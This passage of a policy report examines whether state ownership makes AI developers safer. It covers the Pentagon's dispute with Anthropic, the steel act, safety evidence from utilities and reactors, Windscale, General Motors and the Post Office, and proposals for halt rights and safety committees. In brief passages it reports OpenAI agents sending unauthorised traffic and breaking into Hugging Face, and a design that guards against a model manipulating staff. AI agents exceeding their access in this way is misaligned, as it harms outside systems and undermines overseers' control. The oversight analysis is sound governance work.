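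Her objection matters beyond this dispute because developers commonly train their models to refuse dangerous requests. The majority's reading might let the Pentagon exclude a developer over almost any refusal that interfered with work the Pentagon considered authorised. A company that wanted defence business would then have a strong reason to remove such safeguards before being asked.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin attributed its actions to Anthropic's speech, while the majority in Washington attributed them to the contract dispute. The dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to defence.

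The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

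### Making a private company act

The exclusion could deprive Anthropic of customers, but it couldn't give the Pentagon a version of Claude without the two restrictions. The government would have needed the company's agreement, or a power to give it orders, to get that version. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others. It is much less certain that he could use the Act to make a developer retrain a model or supply one on terms it had never offered. Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use the Act, so no court had to decide the question.

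Britain's Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 is a clearer example of such a power. In April 2025 Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, was preparing to close the country's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe in northern England. The company said it was losing about £700,000 a day, and the furnaces were running short of raw materials. Restarting a furnace that has cooled down can be extremely expensive. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed the act that day.

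Under the act, the business secretary can order a steelmaker to keep certain equipment running, and tell it how, if he thinks that the company has stopped using the equipment or might stop, and that keeping it in use is in the public interest. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, officials can take control of the equipment and do what the company could have done with it, including ordering supplies and managing staff. They can enter the site by force. Failing to comply without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The act leaves compensation for the company to a scheme that ministers can create by regulation.

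Within days the government was running the plant and securing coal and iron ore for it, although Jingye still owned it. Ministers had gained day-to-day control without buying a share, but taxpayers then had to help keep the business going.

An AI law modelled on the steel act could let a minister order a developer to shut down a model, repair a safeguard or admit outside testers. But if Parliament copied the steel act's purpose as well as its powers, the law would, like a veto over closures, help a minister keep a model running rather than stop one.

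Taking over an AI developer would also be harder than taking over a steelworks such as Scunthorpe, where the workers wanted the furnaces to stay open and knew how to run them. If a developer's researchers opposed the minister's order, many could resign and find other jobs quickly. Officials would then control the building and the computers but might not have anyone who could safely change the model.

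### What a shareholding adds

The table compares a government's powers as a regulator, a customer and an owner of ordinary shares. Here, regulation includes export controls and emergency laws like the steel act.

| | Regulation | Contract | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Whatever the law lets officials demand | Whatever the supplier agrees to provide, plus tests of the product | Directors see board papers but usually can't pass them to a ministry |
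| Speed | Hours, if the power already exists | Immediate to stop using a product; months to negotiate new terms | Days to years, depending on the votes and the date of the next election |
| Ordering an action | Only if a statute allows it | Only what the supplier has promised | Only through the board |
| Appointing managers | Rarely, though the steel act lets officials take over | No, unless the contract provides for it | Yes, with enough votes |
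| Judicial review | Available, but often narrow on national security | Courts enforce the terms and can review penalties outside them | Little to review in a shareholder's vote; other investors can sue directors |

Owning shares in Anthropic would have added little to officials' power in June. The government learned about the bypass from another company and stopped access within hours, whereas even a majority shareholder would have had to persuade Anthropic's managers or wait for its board. The shares would also have given officials no say over GPT-5.6. A regulator can apply one rule to every developer without buying a stake in each.

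A majority stake might have made more difference in February. The government could have used most of the votes in an ordinary company to install a board and chief executive willing to accept "all lawful uses". This might still have failed at Anthropic, because a trust with no financial stake in the company has the right to choose most of its directors.

If the government chooses who runs the company, it can also influence decisions that its other powers barely affected in 2026. Export controls kept foreigners from accessing two finished models, and the Pentagon's contract covered only the Pentagon's own use. A chief executive chosen by the government could decide which models to train next, how staff used them internally and how much to spend on safety research. That could be valuable if no statute covered those decisions and the government wanted more care than the managers did.

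The same control would be harder to challenge at a developer the government owned, because a majority shareholder can usually vote out a cautious board without giving a reason. When Anthropic sued, Hegseth had to produce his reasons, and Lin found that they amounted to a four-page memo written after he had announced the ban. She had suspended the measures challenged in her court within three weeks of the lawsuit. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict. That court still required the government to defend itself.

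## Does state ownership make operators safer?

A government can make a developer it controls more careful only if the government wants to and knows enough to act. State-owned AI developers are too few and too new to show whether governments make them more careful. The evidence comes from other industries, and most of it concerns something slightly different from state ownership.

The argument for public ownership is that a government has reason to count harm to other people that a private developer would not have to pay for. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a developer $500 million in profit but prevent $2 billion in expected damage to other people, and courts would make the developer pay for only $100 million of that damage. Private shareholders would lose $400 million by waiting, while a government that owned the whole company and counted all the damage would gain $1.5 billion.

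But a government may also weigh the dividend it has promised voters, the jobs at a data centre, or the prestige of having a national champion. If it finds the safety rules too expensive, it can relax them itself, whereas a private owner would have to lobby to change them.

### Would a public fund be a careful owner?

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the June 2026 announcement of S. 4825, argues for public ownership. Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that fewer than a dozen executives now decide the future of AI, and that the public must be able to slow it down. Under the bill, an independent commission voting half the shares could block decisions that hurt people.

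Sanders also wants the fund to pay a 5% annual dividend, worth more than $1,000 to each person in America. This may be the weakest part of his case for safety, because it would give voters their own reason to oppose a long pause. If a pause cut the fund's value by a tenth, the dividend would fall by about $100 a person. Sanders says that the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in value, but the fund would still shrink, even though the government would have paid nothing for the shares. A supporter could answer that the fund might base its payments on an average of several years, so that one pause would barely reduce them.

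In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) share Senator Bernie Sanders’ aims but think government ownership would work against them. If the fund held Nvidia shares and the company doubled in value from $5 trillion, that holding would double too, so the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The government would also have a reason to remove regulations and suppress competition. Even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*.

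Their main example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large holdings in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener. They think dependence on these companies has held back the Norwegian government's climate policy. The example is weaker than it looks, because the fund invests only outside Norway and usually holds a percent or two of a company. Norway's dependence on oil comes mostly from production taxes and the state's direct holdings, including about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor.

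Taxes can make a government financially dependent on AI companies, just as shares can. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier would prefer to tax the companies, for example on the energy their data centres use, but this tax would also bring in more money as the industry grew. It would not put officials on company boards, as shares can. Their other proposal is a "public option", a model that public institutions build and run, like Switzerland's Apertus, to set a standard that private developers have to match. This would free the developer from investors' demands for profit, but it would also make the government an operator with a budget and reputation to protect.

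R Street, a free-market think tank, objects to even a small government stake. It points to Renault, where the French state spent about $1.3 billion in 2015 to raise its holding from 15% to almost 20%. The larger holding helped the state defeat the board's proposal to keep one vote per share, so it gained double votes as a long-term shareholder. When Airbus's A380 airliner ran more than two years late, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country would lose jobs. R Street also blames state ownership for Deutsche Telekom's slow investment in broadband.

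These examples are good evidence that governments use their shares for political ends, but none concerns safety. R Street doesn't argue that Airbus's aircraft were more dangerous than Boeing's, and it concedes that Airbus's overall results were mixed. It also chose cases that went badly. Someone who fears developers are moving too fast might welcome an owner that slowed them down, but an owner focused on jobs could just as easily oppose a pause.

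The American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* argues that government directors at several rival companies would have reason to manage the whole industry instead of helping each company compete, and that the companies could use those directors to obtain rules that keep out newcomers. The think tank expects innovation to slow and considers this a drawback. But slower development could also be safer, because an owner with half of every leading developer gains little when one of them overtakes another by skipping tests. The same owner could also push all of them to go faster if it was worried about China.

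### Publicly owned utilities break more rules

The best statistical evidence on public ownership comes from American environmental law. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities that provide similar services under the same rules. They studied air pollution at about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and drinking water at 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Their models adjusted for differences such as plant size, a utility's water source, and local poverty and unemployment.

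| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Air: any breach during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Air: serious or persistent breach | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water: testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Air: any penalty after a breach | 1% less likely | No |
| Air: a fine after a breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
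| Water: formal action after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are small in absolute terms. About 5% of power plants and hospitals had a serious air-pollution breach in a given year, and public ownership raised the chance by about one percentage point. The result on testing and reporting may be the most relevant to AI, because a utility that doesn't take its water samples on time has usually failed to do its job, while health violations can come from polluted rivers and be hard for a manager to prevent.

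Konisky and Teodoro offer a political explanation. A private utility can often recover the cost of new equipment from its customers, but a public manager has to ask politicians for the money, and they may not want to raise water charges before an election. Penalties also have less effect on a public body. A regulator can hardly close a city's only water supply, and a fine on a wholly state-owned AI developer would move money from one public account to another.

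A public body may also find it easier to get the law changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, fought environmental laws over its Tellico Dam, lost in court and then won an exemption from Congress. The Canadian government did much the same for its reactor at Chalk River.

The study can't show that public ownership caused the violations. Cities may own the utilities that no company wanted, with old pipes and poor customers, and statistical controls can correct for this only in part. When the researchers included every large polluter instead of only power plants and hospitals, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant. Most of the public facilities also belonged to local governments. Their violations, which may reflect tight budgets, are weak evidence of how Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund will treat HUMAIN.

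The study also does not show that private ownership would be better overall. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warns that privatisation can cause problems such as a loss of accountability, and suggests that better incentives and more help for public bodies might also work.

### Does the profit motive make reactors dangerous?

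Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies, which sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the buyers would neglect safety to increase profits. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity.

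The measures included fires, serious enforcement action by the regulator, and "initiating events", which are unplanned emergency shutdowns. Hausman (2014) describes the estimates as noisy because such events are rare, though the result held up under several methods of analysis. In their paper on *market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai correct what they regard as errors in the data and methods of research on emergency shutdowns, and find a much smaller effect. That effect is no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 are excluded.

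Most of the sellers in this research were investor-owned companies whose prices the state regulated. The sales changed how the owner earned money, and in most cases one private owner replaced another. The research therefore doesn't compare private owners with public ones, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that private owners are safer.

The research weakens the assumption that a stronger profit motive must make an operator less safe. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing until it restarts, so an owner paid by the market loses money from the events that Hausman counted and has a reason to prevent them. That owner might still spend too little on preventing a meltdown, since one might never happen while it owned the plant. None of the reactors had a meltdown, so the data can't show whether it would.

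### Political connections in dangerous Chinese industries

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) examines how political connections relate to worker deaths at 276 listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals, oil and construction. These companies had 1,332 worker deaths between them from 2008 to 2013. A company counted as connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor, a vice-mayor or a more senior official.

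Connected companies had 84 deaths a year per million workers, and the others had 24. After adjusting for other differences, the estimated death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate elsewhere. The pattern also held within the same company when well-connected executives joined or left, which makes it less likely that such executives simply join companies that are already dangerous.

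Connected companies had fewer reported major safety violations than other companies in years without a fatal accident, but the same rate in years with one. This suggests that connections kept inspectors away until somebody died, and that the protection then ended. Connected companies' share prices fell by as much as 9% relative to the others in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, and their well-connected executives became more likely to leave.

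Officials' career incentives also seemed to affect safety. Several provinces adopted a "no safety, no promotion" policy, under which local officials and safety regulators could be promoted only if their area met its safety target. Worker death rates then fell, mainly at politically connected companies. The provinces weren't chosen at random, so Fisman and Wang treat this result as suggestive.

Their study measures personal ties, not state ownership. Connected companies did tend to have more state ownership, but adjusting for it left the main result unchanged. So the findings don't show that a state shareholder makes a company more dangerous. They are more relevant to who runs a developer. Senior officials chair both G42 and HUMAIN, so an inspector might hesitate to confront either company, whatever the size of the government's stake. The study also counts only the deaths that companies and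 officials disclosed. Connected companies may hide more deaths, in which case the true gap would be wider.

### Windscale and the demand for plutonium

An owner can make an operator less safe by interfering with it. An owner with the power to prevent harm can also fail to do so because it doesn't check what the operator is doing. Windscale is mainly an example of interference, though no order from ministers caused the accident.

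The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a state body, ran two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, that made plutonium for Britain's nuclear weapons. By 1957 the government was hurrying to develop a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban tests, and it needed more plutonium as well as tritium, another bomb material. The authority was short of experienced staff.

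The graphite cores stored energy while the reactors ran. To release it safely, operators had to stop normal production and heat the core gently, a procedure called annealing. The authority had lengthened the interval between anneals, which left more time for production but let more energy build up. On 8 October 1957, during an anneal of the first reactor, the operators thought the core was cooling too early and heated it a second time. Their instruments weren't in the hottest places. Some of the fuel caught fire, and the staff discovered this only two days later. They put the fire out with water on 11 October, without knowing whether the water would cause an explosion.

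The government then banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Later estimates attributed up to about 240 cancers to the accident, though nobody could tell which patients' cancers it had caused.

Ministers knew how much material they wanted and how soon, but they had less reason to know how long the core had gone without an anneal, which was a matter for the authority's engineers. The Atomic Energy Authority Act 1954 let the responsible minister give the authority binding directions, though he was not supposed to intervene in detail unless he thought overriding national interests required it. He could have ordered a slower programme, but the government kept asking for more material, and the authority tried to provide it.

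It is hard to say how much this pressure contributed. An official inquiry led by William Penney, who also led the bomb's design, found that the second heating had come too soon and too fast, and criticised the instruments and the lack of proper instructions for the operators. A well-run reactor might have met the same targets without a fire. But each hour of shutdown makes such targets harder to meet, and the understaffed team had little time to study a procedure they didn't fully understand.

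Public ownership had also made the accident less severe. While the reactors were being built, John Cockcroft, who ran the government's atomic research laboratory, insisted on putting filters at the top of their chimneys. This was expensive and awkward, and many engineers thought it pointless, but the filters caught much of the radioactive dust. A private company might have refused to pay for them, though a strict regulator could have required any owner to install them.

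Prime Minister Harold Macmillan received Penney's report within weeks but published only a summary. He was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear secrets again and feared the full report would damage Britain's reputation. The full report did not become public until 1988. In 1959 Parliament created an inspectorate to license nuclear reactors, but exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's reactors.

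### General Motors and the shareholder that stayed out

The US government took a 61% stake in General Motors in July 2009, when it rescued the carmaker from bankruptcy. It had already forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, and it helped to choose the new board. But officials promised that the Treasury would vote only on the board and a few major transactions, leave everything else to the managers, and sell its shares as soon as it reasonably could.

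Some of the company's small cars had a faulty ignition switch. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could turn it out of position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Engineers had approved the switch in 2002 although it fell short of the company's specification. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger version without changing the part number, so investigators comparing newer and older cars couldn't see why only the older ones failed. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

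No public evidence shows that the Treasury knew about the defect, and most senior managers apparently didn't know about it. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who investigated for the company's board, found that the new chief executive, Mary Barra, learned of it only around the time of the recall decision in January 2014. Company lawyers could settle claims of up to $5 million without taking them to the general counsel, so top managers didn't see the pattern of fatal accidents. Prosecutors later said that some employees had understood the danger by the spring of 2012, when the Treasury was still a large shareholder, and that the company had concealed it from the regulator.

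The Treasury sold its last shares on 9 December 2013, less than eight weeks before the company decided on a recall. An earlier recall would probably have added to the taxpayers' loss of about $10 billion. But there is no evidence that anyone delayed the recall to help the Treasury.

As majority owner in 2009 and 2010, the government could have had the board order a review of every fatal accident involving an airbag that didn't open, but it didn't ask for one. A review might have missed the cause, because the unchanged part number confused the company's own engineers, but it would at least have gathered the records of those deaths in one place.

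The government was also the regulator. Staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration suggested investigating the airbags in 2007, and the agency decided against it. In 2010, when the Treasury was the company's largest shareholder, the agency reviewed the data again and still found no reason to investigate. It more likely missed the pattern than went easy on a company the government owned, since it had made the same decision two years before the government held any shares.

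Public ownership neither caused nor uncovered the defect. A more suspicious owner might have found it, but the Treasury had promised to be passive, largely to reassure people who feared political control of the car industry.

### The Post Office and its software

The Post Office case is the closest to AI, because the harm came from software whose owner refused to believe it was faulty. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, showed false shortfalls at local branches. The Post Office accused the sub-postmasters who ran those branches of taking the money, and prosecuted many of them itself. The BBC puts the number wrongly accused at more than 900. Some went to prison, and many lost their homes or businesses.

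The British government owned the Post Office throughout. From 2012 the company's board also included a representative from the government body now called UK Government Investments, who attended the board's audit and risk committee as well. Ministers could choose the chairman, and in 2024 a minister dismissed him.

They had heard the complaints long before 2012. In 2010 Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster who led the campaign for justice, asked to meet the minister, Ed Davey. Davey first replied that Horizon was an operational matter for the Post Office, which the government kept at arm's length, and that a meeting would serve no useful purpose. He met Bates later that year, but officials accepted the company's assurance that the system was sound. In 2013 independent investigators reported two bugs that had affected 76 branches. They also said they had found no system-wide problem so far,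 which the company could quote in its defence.

In its closing submissions to the public inquiry, UK Government Investments admits that it was "at times too trusting" of the Post Office's managers and too ready to dismiss the sub-postmasters' concerns. It says it grasped the scale of the problem only in March 2019, when the sub-postmasters won the first part of their case at the High Court. The board had commissioned outside reviews but had not followed them up properly. UK Government Investments denies that any of its staff knowingly concealed a fault or a wrongful conviction.

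It puts most of the blame on managers who misled the board. It argues that a company has three levels of control, and that if the managers hide a risk and the directors don't find it, the shareholder has little chance of doing so. This is a fair description of many companies, but it is a poor excuse here because the sub-postmasters had taken their complaints to ministers and members of Parliament. The owner chose to believe the managers even though it had a source of information that didn't depend on them.

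A government body under investigation has an interest in this account, so its admissions are more convincing than its excuses. The inquiry hasn't yet published its own view. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists the role of government departments as shareholder among the subjects it is investigating, but the first volume covers the victims' suffering and compensation. That volume also finds that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the original system could make errors, according to The Independent's *Government ‘sympathetic’ to Post Office inquiry’s 19 recommendations*.

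By mid-November 2026 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had not yet published its remaining volumes. Its chairman gave an update in July, exactly a year after the first volume came out (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The inquiry must let everyone it plans to criticise respond before publication. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026) reported that this process would not finish before the end of August and might continue into the autumn. The inquiry's findings on the government as shareholder could be harsher than the government's own account.

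### Interfering, or not looking

The US and British governments stayed out of management at General Motors and the Post Office to avoid political interference. That aim was reasonable, as Windscale shows, but both governments treated asking questions as if it were giving orders. The US Treasury could have asked General Motors for a list of fatal accidents without deciding which cars to recall, and a British minister could have asked for an independent test of Horizon without managing the Post Office.

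Owners also benefit politically from not knowing about a danger. An owner that asks and hears bad news has to act or explain later why it didn't, while one that never asked can say that the matter was operational. A minister responsible for a state-owned developer would likewise be tempted not to ask whenever the safety team's results threatened a popular product.

The two failures can also occur together. The ministers who wanted more plutonium from Windscale interfered by setting the pace of production, but took little interest in how the engineers met it. A government could likewise demand that an AI developer match a foreign rival's model by the summer and leave the company to decide which tests to shorten.

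### How much of this applies to AI?

The statistical studies count events that happen often enough to compare. An average water utility in Konisky and Teodoro's sample had about two testing or reporting violations every three years. Catastrophes caused by an AI model may be far rarer. Suppose five state-owned developers each have a 2% chance of causing one in any year, and five private developers each have a 1% chance. There is a better than one in five chance that none of the ten will cause one in ten years. In that case, nobody could tell from the results that the state-owned developers were twice as dangerous.

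Researchers could instead compare how often developers miss a required test, report an incident late or release a model before finishing its safety documents. Public utilities did worst on this kind of measure, so that finding may carry over to AI better than the others. But the comparison only works if developers have firm duties, such as a testing schedule required by law, and most of the state-owned and state-linked developers haven't published a safety policy of their own.

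Hausman's result is harder to apply to AI developers. Reactor owners lost money from unplanned shutdowns, so safety and profit partly coincided. An AI developer also loses money when its service goes down, but it still earns money from a criminal who uses its model to break into a hospital's computers. Stronger commercial incentives might therefore make a developer's servers more reliable without making it more careful about misuse. An owner that cared about the hospital could do better at preventing misuse, which is the best remaining argument for public ownership.

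Any kind of owner is harder to hold accountable for harms that are hard to trace. The Chinese companies seem to have lost their protection from inspectors when workers died, because a death at a construction site is easy to trace. The cancers from Windscale were harder to trace, and an attack that someone planned with a model's help may be too. The Post Office blamed every error on theft by the sub-postmaster, and a developer could similarly blame a harmful result on the user's instructions. If the government owns the developer, the officials who would have to reject that explanation work for the same government that would pay the compensation.

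Windscale may be the closest precedent for a developer that builds models for defence. The government was the owner and the only customer, it believed that it was in a race, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking the work. With no shareholders to satisfy, the government could have accepted lower output for the sake of safety, but it did not because it wanted the plutonium.

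## How safety decisions could be allocated

The British government pressed Windscale for more plutonium and left the Post Office's managers alone. Both choices ended badly. A better arrangement would let an owner ask questions and stop dangerous work, but not demand faster work. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide decisions in projects that governments run or supervise. OpenAI has a committee whose members must decide on safety without considering shareholders' profits.

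### One project under government control

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether this is wise, but recommends seven features that would make such a project less dangerous:

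1. Information escalation. Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Staff who disagree with a decision can take it to a panel, anonymously if they wish.
2. Pause protocols. Development stops at defined danger thresholds, and both junior staff and the president can halt a training run.
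3. A board of civilian technical experts, with binding powers from Congress.
4. Internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division, which tracks rival countries and plans for crises such as the theft of a model or a coup by people inside the project.
6. A verification project, which develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a future AI treaty.
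7. A plan for automated research, with limits on how much authority AI systems get and how far they can speed up the work.

The list draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't name the experts or say how many there were, so readers can't tell how many supported any particular feature.

Her rules on pausing are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could stop a training run by telling one colleague on duty. That colleague would stay away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. If they couldn't settle the matter, the board would decide whether to resume.

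The president could order a halt alone, but a restart would require a supermajority of the board. The board would also need a supermajority to let a model pass each checkpoint, such as the start of training, the first internal use and any new access to computer systems or data. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case for the next step.

A saboteur or a nervous employee could misuse the right to halt. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but thinks immediate halts are the more cautious choice because some dangers might develop very quickly. A mistaken halt would do little harm if it lasted only an hour.

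A bigger difficulty is that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following her rules would therefore delay AGI. A government that had launched the project to beat China might reject the delay and put the board under great pressure. That is one reason she separates the people who track rivals from those who build the models, since the builders might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster.

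### Allies, companies and gradual control

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States share such a project with its allies and with companies. The partners would jointly fund a large computing cluster and train one model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build bigger clusters and attract other developers by giving the partnership priority access to the best chips. The last stage would be agreements with adversaries.

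The partners could vote on decisions, but Belfield thinks the US government would probably refuse, because it might lose a vote or face gridlock. It would more likely decide alone after notifying or consulting the others. An ally that thought a training run was too dangerous could object and, if that failed, leave. The Netherlands would have some leverage, since the Dutch company ASML is an important link in the supply chain for advanced chips. But a training run could finish before an ally's departure had any effect, so the right to leave is a poor substitute for the authority to stop a run.

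Belfield ranks this joint project above private and purely national ones for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement. His best argument for the safety ranking is that a project with several partners must show them evidence before acting, whereas during the Manhattan Project the US government hid part of the funding from the vice-president, the cabinet and Congress.

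Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are much more pessimistic about a US national project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI before anyone can control it. They rate the project's risks of losing control of AI, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high, but rate misuse as a low risk because a central project could keep dangerous models from spreading. They would prefer governments to build the means to halt frontier development worldwide.

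Government control might also develop without any single project. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), written for the think tank Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke expect the US government to increase its control over private developers through a changing mix of policies, without taking them over. If they are right, Congress may never pass a founding law that could empower a safety board. Each new contract or order would then have to protect the developer's safety decisions separately.

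### A named person and an outside stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a first step that a developer can take alone. Under the proposal, every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI would publicly answer three questions. Who inside it can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

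An answer would have to include a named person, a date, a number and a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested. An organisation that had never tested its mechanism would have to admit it. For each important decision, each organisation would record beforehand who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. The record would name anyone who overrode a warning.

Developers would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A large gap between the two can be a warning sign of what Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt", which builds up when a developer starts its next model before resolving serious questions about the last one. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The comparison doesn't measure safety, because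 a longer check isn't necessarily a better one.

The next step would be a contract that put a supervisor inside each developer. All the developers would contribute to a fund that paid the supervisors. The supervisor could stop the largest training runs, the release of the most capable models, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. Legislation would follow, because a developer can withdraw from a contract.

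Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they concede that no theory shows their measures will work. Publication alone might do little at a state-owned developer, where a minister could override every warning and accept that the record would show it. But a minister who prefers to give orders by telephone would have more to lose if the record had to include those calls.

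### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI comes closest to a working model for separating safety decisions from shareholders' interests. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit parent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity when they deal with safety and security. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, this rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, which makes it harder to drop than an ordinary policy.

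The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's non-profit. A contract between the non-profit and the company gives the committee an effective right to approve what the company does about safety and security. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company, but he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get.

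The non-profit also has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, through a special class of shares. This power is one of the conditions the Delaware attorney general secured (Delaware News, 2025). The non-profit owns only a minority of the company, and Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that such oversight by a minority holder is unusual. The non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a serious weakening of its special shares. If the two sides disagree about the agreement, a San Francisco court decides.

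These terms would let a director support a costly pause without having to argue that it was good for shareholders. But a director could also sincerely cite the mission against a pause, arguing that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of a more careless rival.

When the deal was announced, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since come from Kolter, who testified in a court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Its requests for information had also held up releases on many other occasions. Kolter said the company hadn't resisted, but he didn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted, so it is hard to tell whether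 the committee prevented anything serious.

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, although its members work part-time. OpenAI hadn't published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders couldn't tell exactly what the committee had to approve. Kolter was still the only director who sat on the non-profit's board but not the company's, though OpenAI had until late October to name another. The two newest directors sat on both boards and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

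The committee can do little to stop a problem it doesn't hear about in time, and it isn't known whether anyone told it about the agents' behaviour before the attack. Its best-documented power is to halt a release, but these agents did their damage during internal training and testing.

A government could copy the mission-only rule for a state-owned developer, but the safety committee would need to ignore jobs, national prestige and the date of the next election as well as profit.

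### An allocation of eight decisions

The table below is this report's own synthesis of these proposals and the law on vetoes, directions and nuclear safety. Nobody has adopted or tested it. It assumes a state-owned developer whose board has a safety committee like OpenAI's, with its own staff. The "board" column refers to that committee, and the owner is the ministry or fund that holds the shares.

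| Decision | Operator | Board | Owner | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model above a set size | Proposes; can stop | Consents; can stop | Must be told; can stop | Must be told; can stop |
| Use it internally | Proposes; can stop | Consents; can stop | Must be told; can stop | Must be told; can stop |
| Release it | Proposes; can stop | Consents; can stop | Must be told; can stop | Consents; can stop |
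| Transfer or publish its weights | Proposes; can stop | Consents by two-thirds | Consents | Consents |
| Remove safeguards for a customer | Proposes; can refuse | Consents; can stop | Must be told; can stop | Consents; can stop |
| Halt a run or deployment | Can stop alone | Can stop alone | Can stop alone, in writing | Can stop alone |
| Resume after a serious incident | Proposes | Consents by two-thirds | Must be told; can stop | Consents |
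| Disclose an incident | Reports it | Must be told | Must be told; can't stop it | Must be told; publishes a summary |

The operator makes every proposal, because it has prime responsibility for safety and should be willing to defend the step it wants to take. The owner can't propose or order a release. Its consent is needed only for a transfer of weights, which nobody can undo.

### Easy to stop, harder to restart

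Any of the four parties can halt the work alone because a mistaken halt usually does less harm than a mistaken release. A week's halt that costs $50 million is worthwhile if it removes at least a one in 2,000 chance of $100 billion in harm. A mistaken halt may not be less harmful if it interrupts an essential service that has no backup, such as the supply of medical isotopes from Chalk River.

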